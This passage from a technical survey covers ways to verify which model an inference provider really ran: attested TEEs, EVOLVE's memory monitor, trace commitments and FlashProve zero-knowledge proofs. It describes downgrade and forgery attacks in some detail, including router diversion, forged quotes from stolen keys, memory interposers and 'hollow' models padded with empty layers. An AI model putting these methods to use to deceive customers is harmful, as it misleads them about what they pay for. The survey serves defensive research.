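Here d is the chance that an audit or challenge catches a cheating provider, and ε is the chance that an honest one loses its deposit by mistake. With d = 5% and ε = 0, the penalty in the example has to exceed 1.6 cents per answer. With ε = 1%, it has to exceed 2 cents. If ε equalled d, no penalty would deter cheating, so a protocol that punishes every mismatch needs exactly reproducible computation.

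Challengers who prove that an answer is false should receive enough of the penalty to cover the cost of recomputing it. The random audits cost money even when nobody cheats, but if a single auditor recomputes 5% of the answers, the total computing cost rises by only about 5%.

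## Proof that the requested model ran inside the protected machine

A receipt relies on the measured software to identify the model that produced the answer. This is riskier when several models share one attested machine, because a bug can then attribute one model's answer to another.

Suppose a provider keeps a large and a small model in the same confidential virtual machine, and a routing program inside it passes each request to the model the customer ordered. An attacker exploits a bug in the serving software to change the router's stored location for the large model. The small model then answers, and the software signs the answer with the large model's weight hash. Alternatively, the router works correctly, but the small model's code overwrites the buffer holding the large model's answer before the software signs it. In both cases the receipt passes every check and the launch measurement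 stays the same.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that such bugs are common in widely used machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. A provider could exploit a bug in its own reviewed software to serve the small model while its quotes remain valid.

### What static attestation leaves open

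In static property attestation, software inside a TEE hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation, such as training or inference, and the hardware signs the hashes. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) was the first general framework of this kind, built on an older type of Intel TEE. Its evidence for each answer covers hashes of the model, the input and the output. In tests on small classifiers, producing a separate hardware quote for each answer added between 39% and 3,955% to the running time. The paper gives the overhead as 0.17 to 1.17% if the software signs with an attested key instead, but the times it reports correspond to 17 to 117%. For the smallest classifier, measuring and signing took 0.88 milliseconds, compared with 0.75 milliseconds for the inference itself.

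*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models running on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. The signed evidence also covers the tokenizer and the GPU's attestation. With Llama 3.1 8B, producing evidence for a single inference raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the software had to hash the 15-gigabyte model. A 50-question session needs only one hash, and its total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

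The PAL\*M team used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to prove, among other properties, that if a verifier accepts the evidence, the output is the result of applying the requested operation to the input. However, the proof assumes that the software inside the virtual machine can be trusted, which no longer holds if an attacker exploits a bug in it. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, a co-author of both systems, lists this limitation: "Guarantees are uncertain with run-time attacks". The slides also list routers that choose between a simple and a complex model as a problem for future work.

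### The three claims, and why microcontroller designs do not carry over

A proof of execution makes three claims about an operation, which here means running one particular model:

- The machine had the requested operation installed.
- The operation ran in response to this request.
- Only that run of the operation wrote the reported output.

Static attestation gives good evidence for the first claim, but for the other two it relies on the software behaving as intended.

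Researchers developed proofs of execution mainly for microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier sends a nonce, the name of a function and sometimes an input. A trusted component monitors the function as it runs and aborts if anything interferes. If the function finishes, the component signs the nonce, the function's code, the input and the output together.

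VECODI applies this to neural networks on a chip with Arm's TrustZone-M, which divides memory into a secure and a normal part. The inference code runs in the normal part, but a small program in the secure part controls access to that code's memory. The evidence is meant to reveal when the right device computed an answer with a different model. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time.

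A confidential virtual machine has no equivalent internal division. Its hardware boundary encloses the operating system, libraries and all the models together, so it keeps the host out but does not stop one model's code from writing to another's output. The component that records whether a run was clean also needs memory that no other program can change. The guest operating system cannot safely provide this because the attacker may have taken it over.

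Some systems build separate compartments inside a confidential virtual machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that these systems depend on features of one manufacturer's chips or on software outside the TEE. The systems attest the code loaded into each compartment, but this does not establish which code produced a particular output.

### How EVOLVE works

EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, provides the missing division in software. It adds a step to the compiler and a monitor to the virtual firmware, the small program that starts a confidential virtual machine.

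Before deployment, the compiler inserts a call to the monitor wherever the application would write to memory outside its stack (the area for a function's temporary variables). It does the same for indirect calls, where the program looks up the address of the next function while running. An attacker who can change that address can send the program to another model's code. The compiler doesn't change calls to a fixed address.

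The build also gives every component its own range of memory addresses. Each model's code has its own section, and library code used by several models has a shared section. The input, the output, the monitor and the record of violations have sections in the firmware's part of memory. When the machine starts, the monitor stores their boundaries in a table. The attestation covers the monitor and the modified application, so a provider cannot leave out the checks without changing the measurement.

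For each request, the monitor authorises one model and assigns the shared library to it. Whenever the program tries to write to memory, the monitor looks up two addresses: the destination and the place in the code that requested the write. An address a belongs to a section if

start ≤ a < end.

If the destination is the output, the write is authorised only if

running AND (caller in section c OR (owner = c AND caller in library)).

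Here c is the requested model and owner is the model the library is currently assigned to. This lets models share a library without letting all of its users write the answer.

The monitor keeps four flags, and the evidence is valid only if all of them equal 1 at the end. Two record that the operation began and finished. The other two start at 1 and fall to 0 if the monitor detects a forbidden write or a forbidden indirect call. The application cannot reset the flags, because the monitor blocks its writes to the section that holds them.

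### One honest request and one diverted request

Suppose a machine holds a large and a small decision-tree model, and a customer orders the large one.

1. The customer sends the choice of model, the input and a nonce. The monitor stores the input, checks that the large model has a registered section, authorises it and sets the "begun" flag.
2. The large model runs and writes its answer. The monitor finds that the destination is the output and the caller is in the large model's section, so it allows the write.
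3. The model finishes, and the monitor sets the "finished" flag. It places the input, including the choice of model, together with the output, the flags and the nonce in REPORTDATA, and the machine obtains a quote.
4. The customer checks the quote's signature, the measurement and the nonce, compares the input and output with their own copies, and confirms that all four flags are 1.

For the next request, an attacker has changed a function address so that the large model's code jumps to the small model. The monitor sees an indirect call into an unauthorised section and sets the call flag to 0, but lets the call continue. The small model then tries to write its answer to the output, and the write flag falls to 0 as well. The main text of the paper says that the monitor blocks this write, while the appendix says that the write goes through. The customer rejects the answer in either case:

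| Flag | Honest request | Small model writes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Begun | 1 | 1 |
| Finished | 1 | 1 |
| No forbidden writes | 1 | 0 |
| No forbidden indirect calls | 1 | 0 |

The quote for the diverted request is genuine, so a customer who checked only its signature and measurement would accept the wrong answer.

The host could also change the order by replacing "large" with "small" before the request reaches the machine. The small model would then run as the authorised model, and all four flags would be 1. However, the input in the quote would contain "small", so the customer has to compare that input with the original order to detect the change.

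EVOLVE checks which code writes the answer but not which weights that code reads, which leaves a gap for downgrade attacks. In the neural-network tests, the shared library receives each model's layer sizes and weights as data. If an attacker made the large model's code pass the small model's weights to the library, the authorised model's code would still be calling the library, and every flag could stay at 1. The published rules also do not count overwriting a model's weights as a violation. Keeping the weights and their addresses in read-only memory would make both attacks harder, but the paper requires this only for code.

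### What the tests and proofs cover

The prototype runs on Intel TDX. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained decision-tree models and simple neural networks in two sizes, small and large, on five public datasets, and put both sizes of each type in one application. The largest model was 29 megabytes.

| Measurement | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per request, relative to no monitoring | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |
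| Build time, relative to no monitoring | 1.15–1.17 times | 1.17–1.18 times |

The slowest case took 3.73 times as long as normal, and the largest absolute delay was under 2 milliseconds. The time per request includes a fixed step of about 0.02 milliseconds to create the attestation report, which hides much of the slowdown in very fast models. Excluding that step, all but the two largest decision-tree models took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long, and the neural networks took 1.2 to 7 times as long.

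Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown depends on how much the model calculates between writes. A million monitored writes per answer would add about half a second. Checking an indirect call took 0.8 microseconds with two models in memory and 2.9 with ten.

The researchers wrote the monitor's basic checks in F\*, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. The proofs cover fourteen small functions, including the address comparison, the rule for writing the output and the test that all four flags equal 1. They do not cover the compiler step or the rest of the monitor, which finds the caller's address and acts on the results. A mistake there could give a correct check the wrong address. The researchers base their argument for EVOLVE's security on its design and these proofs, and report no test attacks on the prototype. They also exclude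 physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks.

### The distance to a large language model

At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model is about 4,800 times the size of the largest model in these tests. The main obstacle, however, is that EVOLVE works only for inference on the CPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues state that its added checks cannot detect memory writes by a GPU, so a GPU could write the wrong model's results without triggering the checks. Covering those writes would require extending the monitor's rules to the GPU.

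Nvidia's drivers, which secure the connection to the GPU, also need an operating-system kernel, but EVOLVE's test applications run directly on the virtual firmware without one. A kernel can change which physical memory an address refers to, so fixed address ranges would no longer reliably separate the models. Sending all the kernel's writes through the monitor would be slow. The researchers leave both problems to future work and suggest llama.cpp, a program that can run language models on a CPU, as a possible extension.

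The closest work on GPUs is *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a system from Nvidia for robots and other embedded devices. The paper describes an attack called kernel substitution, in which an attacker makes the CPU launch a different but legitimate GPU program (a "kernel"), such as one for another model or a lower precision. Checking that the GPU program is unmodified would not reveal the substitution.

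WarpGuard records which point in the CPU program launched each GPU program, along with a hash of the GPU program's instructions and the number of threads. A verifier compares this record with a list of what each point may launch. WarpGuard also traces the execution path inside the GPU. Threads run in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction, so one thread can record the path for its whole group.

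Recording only function calls slowed eight vision models by 1.9 to 6.9 times on a small Jetson Orin Nano board. Recording every short block of instructions slowed them by 15.5 to 120 times. The prototype detected a reproduced attack that used a memory bug to redirect a GPU program. It did not check launches automatically, so someone had to compare the list by hand.

WarpGuard would need major changes to detect a downgrade by a provider. It assumes that the operating system and GPU drivers are trustworthy, but a provider may control both. Its hash covers the GPU program's instructions but not the model weights, and two language models from the same family can run on largely the same GPU programs. Lindenmeier and colleagues also leave out GPU programs that software such as PyTorch generates while running. They note that hardware for recording execution can bring the overhead below 5% on CPUs,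 but that Nvidia GPUs have no such hardware publicly available.

Until such tools exist for GPUs, the practical alternative is to give each large model its own confidential virtual machine and signing key. A request routed to the wrong machine would then produce a receipt with the wrong weight hash. Separate machines would be wasteful for dozens of small classifiers, but they would add little overhead for a model that already fills one or more GPUs. An attacker who exploited a bug in the serving software could still load other weights or overwrite an answer before the software signed it.

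## Checking the computation without trusting the hardware

A provider can also tie an answer to committed weights without a chip manufacturer's signature, using either a trace commitment or a zero-knowledge proof of inference. In a trace commitment, the provider commits to a hash of the model's intermediate results, then reveals a few that the verifier picks at random. This adds little computation but works best against a provider that runs a clearly different model. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that every step of the computation was correct. A provider can now prove a short request to a 400-billion-parameter model in about a minute, but generating the proof takes far more GPU time than generating the answer.

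### Checking random paths through the model

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, start from the way a neural network computes. The value of each neuron, its activation, depends on neurons in the layer before:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here the a_i are the activations that feed into neuron j, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The execution trace is the list of all activations. Anyone with a neuron's inputs and weights can recompute its activation with a few thousand multiplications and no GPU.

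The simplest test would be to recompute one randomly chosen neuron. The researchers rejected it because their experiments showed that the activations usually give a substitute away only in the late layers. If the errors appear in the last 4 of 32 equal layers, seven out of eight random checks land too early. Their protocol instead follows a path through every layer:

1. After training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
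2. The provider runs the model and sends the answer with a Merkle root of the execution trace.
3. The verifier picks an output neuron at random. The provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them, with Merkle proofs that all these values match the two commitments.
4. The verifier recomputes the neuron and compares the result with the revealed activation.
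5. The verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, which has to match the customer's prompt.

The provider has to send the Merkle root before it learns the path. Otherwise it could answer with a small model and compute consistent activations only for the neurons under inspection.

In a simplified network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, one path uses about 131,000 of the 537 million weights, or 0.02%. Anchuri and colleagues tested the protocol on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B. Producing the evidence took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, but the evidence was somewhat larger than such a proof. When the substitute behaved very differently from the advertised model, the test detected it every time.

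The researchers call the corresponding guarantee other-model soundness. It rests on two conditions. Two models whose outputs differ by more than some distance δ must also have clearly different traces, except with probability ε_sep. The test must detect such a difference, except with probability ε_tst. The chance of missing a substitution is then at most

ε_sep + ε_tst.

Both probabilities come from experiments with particular models and prompts, so they may not hold for a substitute that nobody has tried.

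A provider could also run a small model and forge a trace for the large one. Anchuri and colleagues tried to do this by searching for suitable activations with gradient descent and by working backwards from the false answer. They also swapped output scores in an honest run. All three attacks failed, but this does not rule out better ones, and the researchers leave security against arbitrary forgeries of a language model's output as an open problem. A path can easily miss a small change among tens of thousands of output scores. This matters more for tampering than for downgrades, because a provider that has already run the right model saves nothing by altering its answer.

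Even a weak check can catch a provider that cheats often. If a check detects 10% of substituted answers, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 29 substituted answers. A penalty can then make cheating unprofitable, as in Optimistic TEE-Rollups.

The protocol has two drawbacks. First, the verifier sees real weights and activations, so repeated checks gradually reveal parts of a closed model, which the researchers suggest hiding with zero-knowledge techniques. Second, the provider has to keep the trace until the verifier sends its challenge. In the simplified network, a trace with 16-bit activations takes 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 megabytes for a 1,000-token conversation.

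### Committing to activations with polynomials

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials to keep the evidence short. In the basic method, the provider finds a polynomial f such that f(ω₁) is the first activation, f(ω₂) the second, and so on for all the activations. A one-time setup chooses a secret number τ and publishes encoded powers of it. The provider can use these to compute the commitment, an encoded version of f(τ), without learning τ.

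Suppose the verifier asks for the activation at the point ω, and the provider claims that it is y. The polynomial f(X) − y is divisible by X − ω exactly when f(ω) = y. The provider therefore computes

q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − ω)

and sends an encoded q(τ). The verifier checks, using only encoded numbers, that

f(τ) − y = q(τ) × (τ − ω).

Anyone who knows τ can make this equation hold for a false y. The customer therefore has to trust that whoever ran the setup deleted τ, much as a customer relying on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

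Baser and colleagues find the polynomial faster by arranging the activations in a grid with several dimensions instead of a list. For 4,096 values, a two-dimensional grid cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. They then combine many commitments in a tree with a single root. In a tree with 16.8 million entries, verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 63 milliseconds for a similar tree built from one-variable polynomials and 17 seconds for a Merkle tree. The Merkle figure is hard to explain, because with 64 branches per node, a Merkle proof in that tree contains only 252 hashes, which an ordinary processor can check in under a millisecond.

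To save work, the verifier ranks the model's layers by their likely influence on the output and challenges the highest-ranked ones. If a dishonest provider can predict which layers will be challenged, it could compute those more faithfully than the rest.

With Llama 2, the commitments added 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and verification took 0.12% of the inference time. Baser and colleagues report that their method was up to 48% more robust than the best earlier method against attacks designed to evade detection. The earlier method required the verifier to have a GPU.

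These checks add little overhead, but they give a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole computation. Opening a commitment shows that the provider has not changed an activation since committing to it, but the provider could have committed to a false one. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance" and that the chance of accepting a wrong output depends on which layers the verifier challenges. To link an activation to the advertised weights, the verifier has to recompute it from those weights, as in the path test, or compare it with a value from a trusted source.

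### Rounding errors and close substitutes

The path test compares a revealed activation with a recomputed one. GPU results vary slightly even when the provider runs the correct model, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, and a substitute model whose activations stay within that tolerance will pass.

The tolerance a verifier needs depends on how much it recomputes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) summarises activations with a locality-sensitive hash, which lets a verifier recognise two sets of activations as close even if they are not identical. Baser and colleagues point out that the verifier has to rerun the model to make this comparison, which requires the weights and a large GPU. Small differences from all the layers can then add up, and the tolerance has to cover the total. In the path test, each step starts from activations the provider has already committed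 to, so the tolerance only has to cover the rounding in that step and can be tighter.

Suppose a provider uses an 8-bit copy of the model, which shifts each activation in a single step by a random amount. The shifts are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's usual size, and a path contains 32 independent checks.

| Tolerance | Chance that the copy passes one check | Chance that it passes all 32 |
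|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2% | 95% | 23% |
| 3% | 99.7% | 92% |

If the tolerance is tripled, a downgrade that would almost certainly have been detected will almost certainly pass. The real shifts depend on the model and the quantisation method, so a verifier would have to measure them, along with the variation between honest machines, before choosing a threshold. TAO did this for each type of operation.

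Other-model soundness covers only substitutes whose outputs differ by more than δ, so it often doesn't cover an 8-bit copy. The path test may still detect such a copy if the tolerance is tight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

With deterministic serving, the same request always produces exactly the same numbers, so the tolerance could be zero. An 8-bit copy would then almost certainly fail within a few checks. An auditor who has the weights and suitable hardware could also rerun a random sample of requests and compare one hash for each. The provider could delete its traces and recompute them if challenged. On an ordinary server this would be unsafe, because the recomputed trace might not match the commitment.

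The overhead of deterministic computation varies widely. Thinking Machines, an AI company that uses it in its training runs, reports 5%, far less than the slowdown from Verde's reproducible routines. A busy inference service handles constantly changing batches of requests, so its overhead could differ from both.

### Proving a whole forward pass

A zero-knowledge proof of inference covers every step of the forward pass, the computation that turns a model's input into scores for the next token. The architecture A, the prompt x, the answer y and the weight commitment Com(W) are public. The provider proves that it knows weights W that match the commitment and make A produce y from x. The verifier learns nothing more about W.

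It may seem surprising that anyone can check billions of multiplications without repeating them. A simple example is a test for the matrix product C = AB, where A, B and C are now matrices. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

Cr = A(Br).

If C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, computing the product by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the verifier needs only commitments to the matrices. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the provider derives the random values from a hash of its commitments so far, so it cannot pick values that would let a wrong result pass.

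Such tests need exact arithmetic, so the provider converts the model to integers with fixed rounding rules and uses public lookup tables for functions such as exponentials. The result is the same on every machine, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for numerical differences.

Proving the computation adds heavily to the provider's workload, because the provider has to express every operation in a form that the proof system can handle. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. *Hollow-LLM Attack* reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models may not fit into one proof, so the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) divides large operations into segments, proves each one and merges the proofs step by step. This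 keeps the final proof the same size even for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

The gap has narrowed quickly. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described the progress of the previous two years. The workshop's organisers consider real-time proofs for the most capable models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### FlashProve

The clearest sign of progress is FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) cites routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model as one reason for the work.

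In FlashProve's offline stage, the provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. In the online stage, the provider records the matrix multiplications, rounding steps and non-linear operations for a request and proves that they are correct for the committed weights. The proofs rely on hash functions, so customers don't have to trust anyone to delete a secret number.

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The test used publicly available 4-bit weights, converted to integers, and one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores. The figures below come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the technical report; *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026); and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

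| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the weight commitment | About 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| One-time download for the customer | About 6.5 MB |
| Maximum context | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving one request by itself | About 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds |
| Proof size per request | 18.78 MB |
| Verification on a CPU | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |

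The GPU proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second. Batching helps because the requests share some of the work needed to check the weights. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens per second but was unreliable on an 80 GB GPU.

The work also stays manageable because the proof covers only the parameters that Maverick uses for each token, about 17 billion, and because the GPU loads the 232 GB of weights a section at a time from the server's main memory. The proof also confirms that the model's internal router picked the right parts of the model, without revealing which ones.

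A system called VerInf produced the only earlier proof for this model. It took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, and the proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much less powerful than an H100 server, so hardware accounts for part of the difference in speed.

Press reports often say that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. According to 孙, the researchers compared proving with prefill, the stage where a serving program reads a text all at once. They ran an 8-bit version of Maverick in vLLM on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per request, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Generating text one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratio would probably be lower for a request with a long answer.

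Proving is still expensive. Each request in a batch of 24 takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time to prove. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about 0.8 cents per request, or $7.60 per million tokens. Proving a random 1% of requests would cost far less, using 72 to 94% as much GPU time as the provider spends on prefill.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable, a commercial rival to FlashProve, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and states that its system supports up to 16,000 tokens of context. The system proves non-linear operations in floating-point arithmetic but rounds matrix multiplications to integers.

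### What one FlashProve proof covers

In the main test, each proof showed only that the committed model gave the first output token its highest score. A provider could satisfy such a proof by generating that token with the advertised model and the rest of the answer with a cheaper one.

The researchers also tested proofs that check every token of the reply, which a customer worried about a downgrade needs, and found no measurable increase in proving time. Counting only reply tokens, the speed was 39.1 tokens per second, which implies about 360 reply tokens in each 1,024-token request.

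These proofs assume greedy decoding, which most services don't use. A proof can cover random sampling if the provider commits to the random seed beforehand, as the zero-knowledge systems discussed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* would require. The verifier can then confirm that the seed, the temperature and the model's scores produce each token. Without a fixed seed, a provider could generate an answer with a small model and argue that the large one could have written it.

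Converting the model to integers could also cause an honest answer to fail the check. If the provider serves the ordinary floating-point version but proves the integer version, the two may choose different tokens when the highest scores are nearly equal. 孙 lists such differences in arithmetic among the system's limits. The provider could avoid them by serving the integer version to customers as well. Alternatively, the verifier could accept tokens that score close to the highest, but that would bring back a tolerance that could let a similar model pass.

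The 1,024-token limit covers the prompt and the answer together, which rules out most programming work and long documents. A provider cannot simply prove a long conversation in separate pieces, because each new token can depend on everything before it.

To avoid making customers wait, the provider sends the answer before proving it on separate hardware. A customer may therefore act on a false answer several minutes before the check fails.

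Finally, the customer has to trust the program that checks the proof. Anthropic used Claude to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two agreed on every test proof. However, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, as Pogorelec notes, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

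The program that generates the proofs has no such formal guarantees. This is less of a concern for customers, since a correct verifier will reject a false proof however the provider made it. But a mistake in the program could reveal information about a provider's secret weights.

### A valid proof for a hollow model

A provider that keeps its weights private can commit to a small model disguised as a large one, and this cannot be detected even with a perfect proof of the computation. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes two ways to build this disguise without training.

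To add depth, the provider inserts layers that do nothing. A transformer layer adds the results of two calculations to its input:

X_att = X + H·W_O
X′ = X_att + G·W₂

Here X is the layer's input, H comes from the attention step, G comes from the feed-forward step, and W_O and W₂ are weight matrices. If the provider sets both matrices to zero, the layer's output X′ equals X, so the provider can skip the layer.

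To add width, the provider can store several copies of the same numbers. If a small model's internal state is x, a model twice as wide can use (x, x). Its weight matrices contain two copies of the small model's matrices, with zeros elsewhere:

(x, x) × [M 0; 0 M] = (xM, xM)

The normalisation steps still work because (x, x) has the same average and spread as x. The provider computes xM once and copies the result.

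Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while the 70B version has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. A provider could double the small model's width, add 48 empty layers and declare the larger architecture. The proof would be valid because the declared architecture, run with these weights, does produce the 8B model's answers, and customers would pay the 70B model's price for them.

The provider saves most if it has to prove only a few audited answers, because proving every answer with FlashProve would currently take far more GPU time than the provider could save by using a smaller model. A hollow model also works against trace commitments, since a path through it is consistent with the committed weights.

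The remedy is to establish the expected weights independently of the provider. For an open model, the customer can recompute the commitment from the published files, as with Tinfoil's root hash. If the commitment includes a random value to hide the weights, the provider has to disclose that value too. The customer must also be able to reproduce the conversion of the weights to integers, or a provider could make other changes during that step. *Hollow-LLM Attack* excludes services that have public weights or an outside reference, because customers can check those services' weights independently.

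For a closed model, the developer's commitment can reveal that a reseller swapped the model, but not that the developer itself supplied a hollow one. To detect that, someone outside the company has to inspect the weights or test the committed model, as in Imamura's proposal. An inspector would quickly notice layers full of zeros, though the developer could try to disguise them. Testing has the advantage of measuring how well the model works, which is usually what customers care about, rather than how many parameters it has.

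### Comparison with attestation

| | Hardware attestation | Trace commitments | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer has to trust | The chip manufacturer, the machine's physical security and the measured software | Hash functions or a secret setup, and experiments on how well the checks detect other models | The cryptography and the verifier program |
| Extra cost for the provider | A few percent on a well-configured server, over 60% in the worst test | About 1% in TensorCommitments; milliseconds per query in the path test | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill in FlashProve |
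| When the evidence is complete | When the answer ends, with a signed receipt | After the verifier's challenge | About one to four minutes after proving starts in FlashProve |
| Can the provider read the prompt? | Not if the customer encrypts it to the TEE | Yes | Yes |
| Does the verifier see the weights? | No | Some of them in the path test | No |

Hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and trace commitments all depend on an independently fixed commitment to the model's weights. They differ most in how they fail. An attacker who extracts a key from a chip can use it to forge attestation evidence, but not a zero-knowledge proof. Stolen hardware keys don't affect trace commitments either, but trace commitments may fail to detect that a close copy has replaced the model.

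Neither cryptographic method hides the prompt from the provider, because the provider needs it to run the model. A hospital that sends patient records would still want a TEE. The hospital could ask the provider to sign every answer inside the TEE and generate zero-knowledge proofs for a few answers chosen at random, provided that the proof program also runs on protected hardware. At present, this would only work for short requests, because FlashProve cannot handle a prompt and answer that total more than 1,024 tokens.

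## How attested inference has failed

Chip makers designed confidential computing to protect a tenant's data from the software on a rented machine, but in a downgrade attack the suspect may own the machine. A provider with its own servers can open the case and attach equipment to the memory, and the manufacturers don't promise to protect against that. Intel (2025) says the memory encryption in its server processors offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access. AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope, and Nvidia excludes sophisticated ones.

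*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that server TEEs are designed to rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. A customer who relies on a quote to rule out a downgrade still depends on the provider for physical security whenever the provider owns the hardware.

### Stolen keys and forged quotes

In autumn 2025, two teams attacked Intel's older SGX protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory and the rest of the server. The hardware for one attack, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. Intel acknowledges that both methods can be used against attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that both attacks worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

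Chuang and colleagues' attack, TEE.fail, followed within weeks and works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attack exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. It also requires control of the operating system, which a provider already has. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

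The researchers extracted the processor's certification key from a fully patched Intel server that still counted as trusted. That key certifies the key that signs quotes, so they could then sign any quote on any computer, without a TEE. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran a language model front end outside any TEE while passing the GPU check. Linking the CPU's evidence to the GPU's gives no protection if the CPU quote is forged.

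Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. A provider that stole a receipt-signing key this way could show customers the attested machine's genuine quote and sign receipts for answers generated elsewhere.

A provider with a stolen Intel key can run an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary server and forge a quote containing the measurement of the reviewed software, the customer's nonce and a receipt key that the provider controls. The provider can then put the weight hash of the 70-billion-parameter model in its receipts, and all six of the customer's checks will pass.

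The equipment would soon pay for itself. Replacing a 16-bit copy of a 405-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit one frees about five GPUs, which at $3 an hour each saves $1,000 in less than three days. The expertise required and the legal risk would be much bigger obstacles for a provider than the price of the parts. The forgery might also be detectable, because every quote forged with one key traces back to the same processor, which would look odd if the provider claimed to have hundreds of machines.

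The manufacturers have not offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's view that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible because, they report, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on current processors with an update.

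Newer attacks are cheaper. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that makes a server's memory silently keep old data. The data is still encrypted, but the processor can't detect that it is out of date. The device costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On Intel TDX, the researchers overwrote the launch measurement, so that a virtual machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. The attacker doesn't have to steal a key, because the false measurement is already in place when the hardware reports it. The attack requires control of the server's software and brief physical access, both of which a provider has if it owns its servers.

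*Mior* (2026), from the same month, is a software attack on AMD SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. It leaves important memory protections switched off and lets the hypervisor, the host program that runs the virtual machines, forge valid attestation reports. The exclusion of physical attacks does not cover this case, since the purpose of SEV-SNP is to keep out a malicious hypervisor. *SKYFALL*, another software attack on AMD processors, reads data from inside a confidential virtual machine. If that data included a receipt key, the provider could forge receipts without forging a quote.

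### The break-ins of November 2026

Two providers of attested inference reported break-ins in November 2026. In both cases, the intruder exploited ordinary weaknesses in software and settings.

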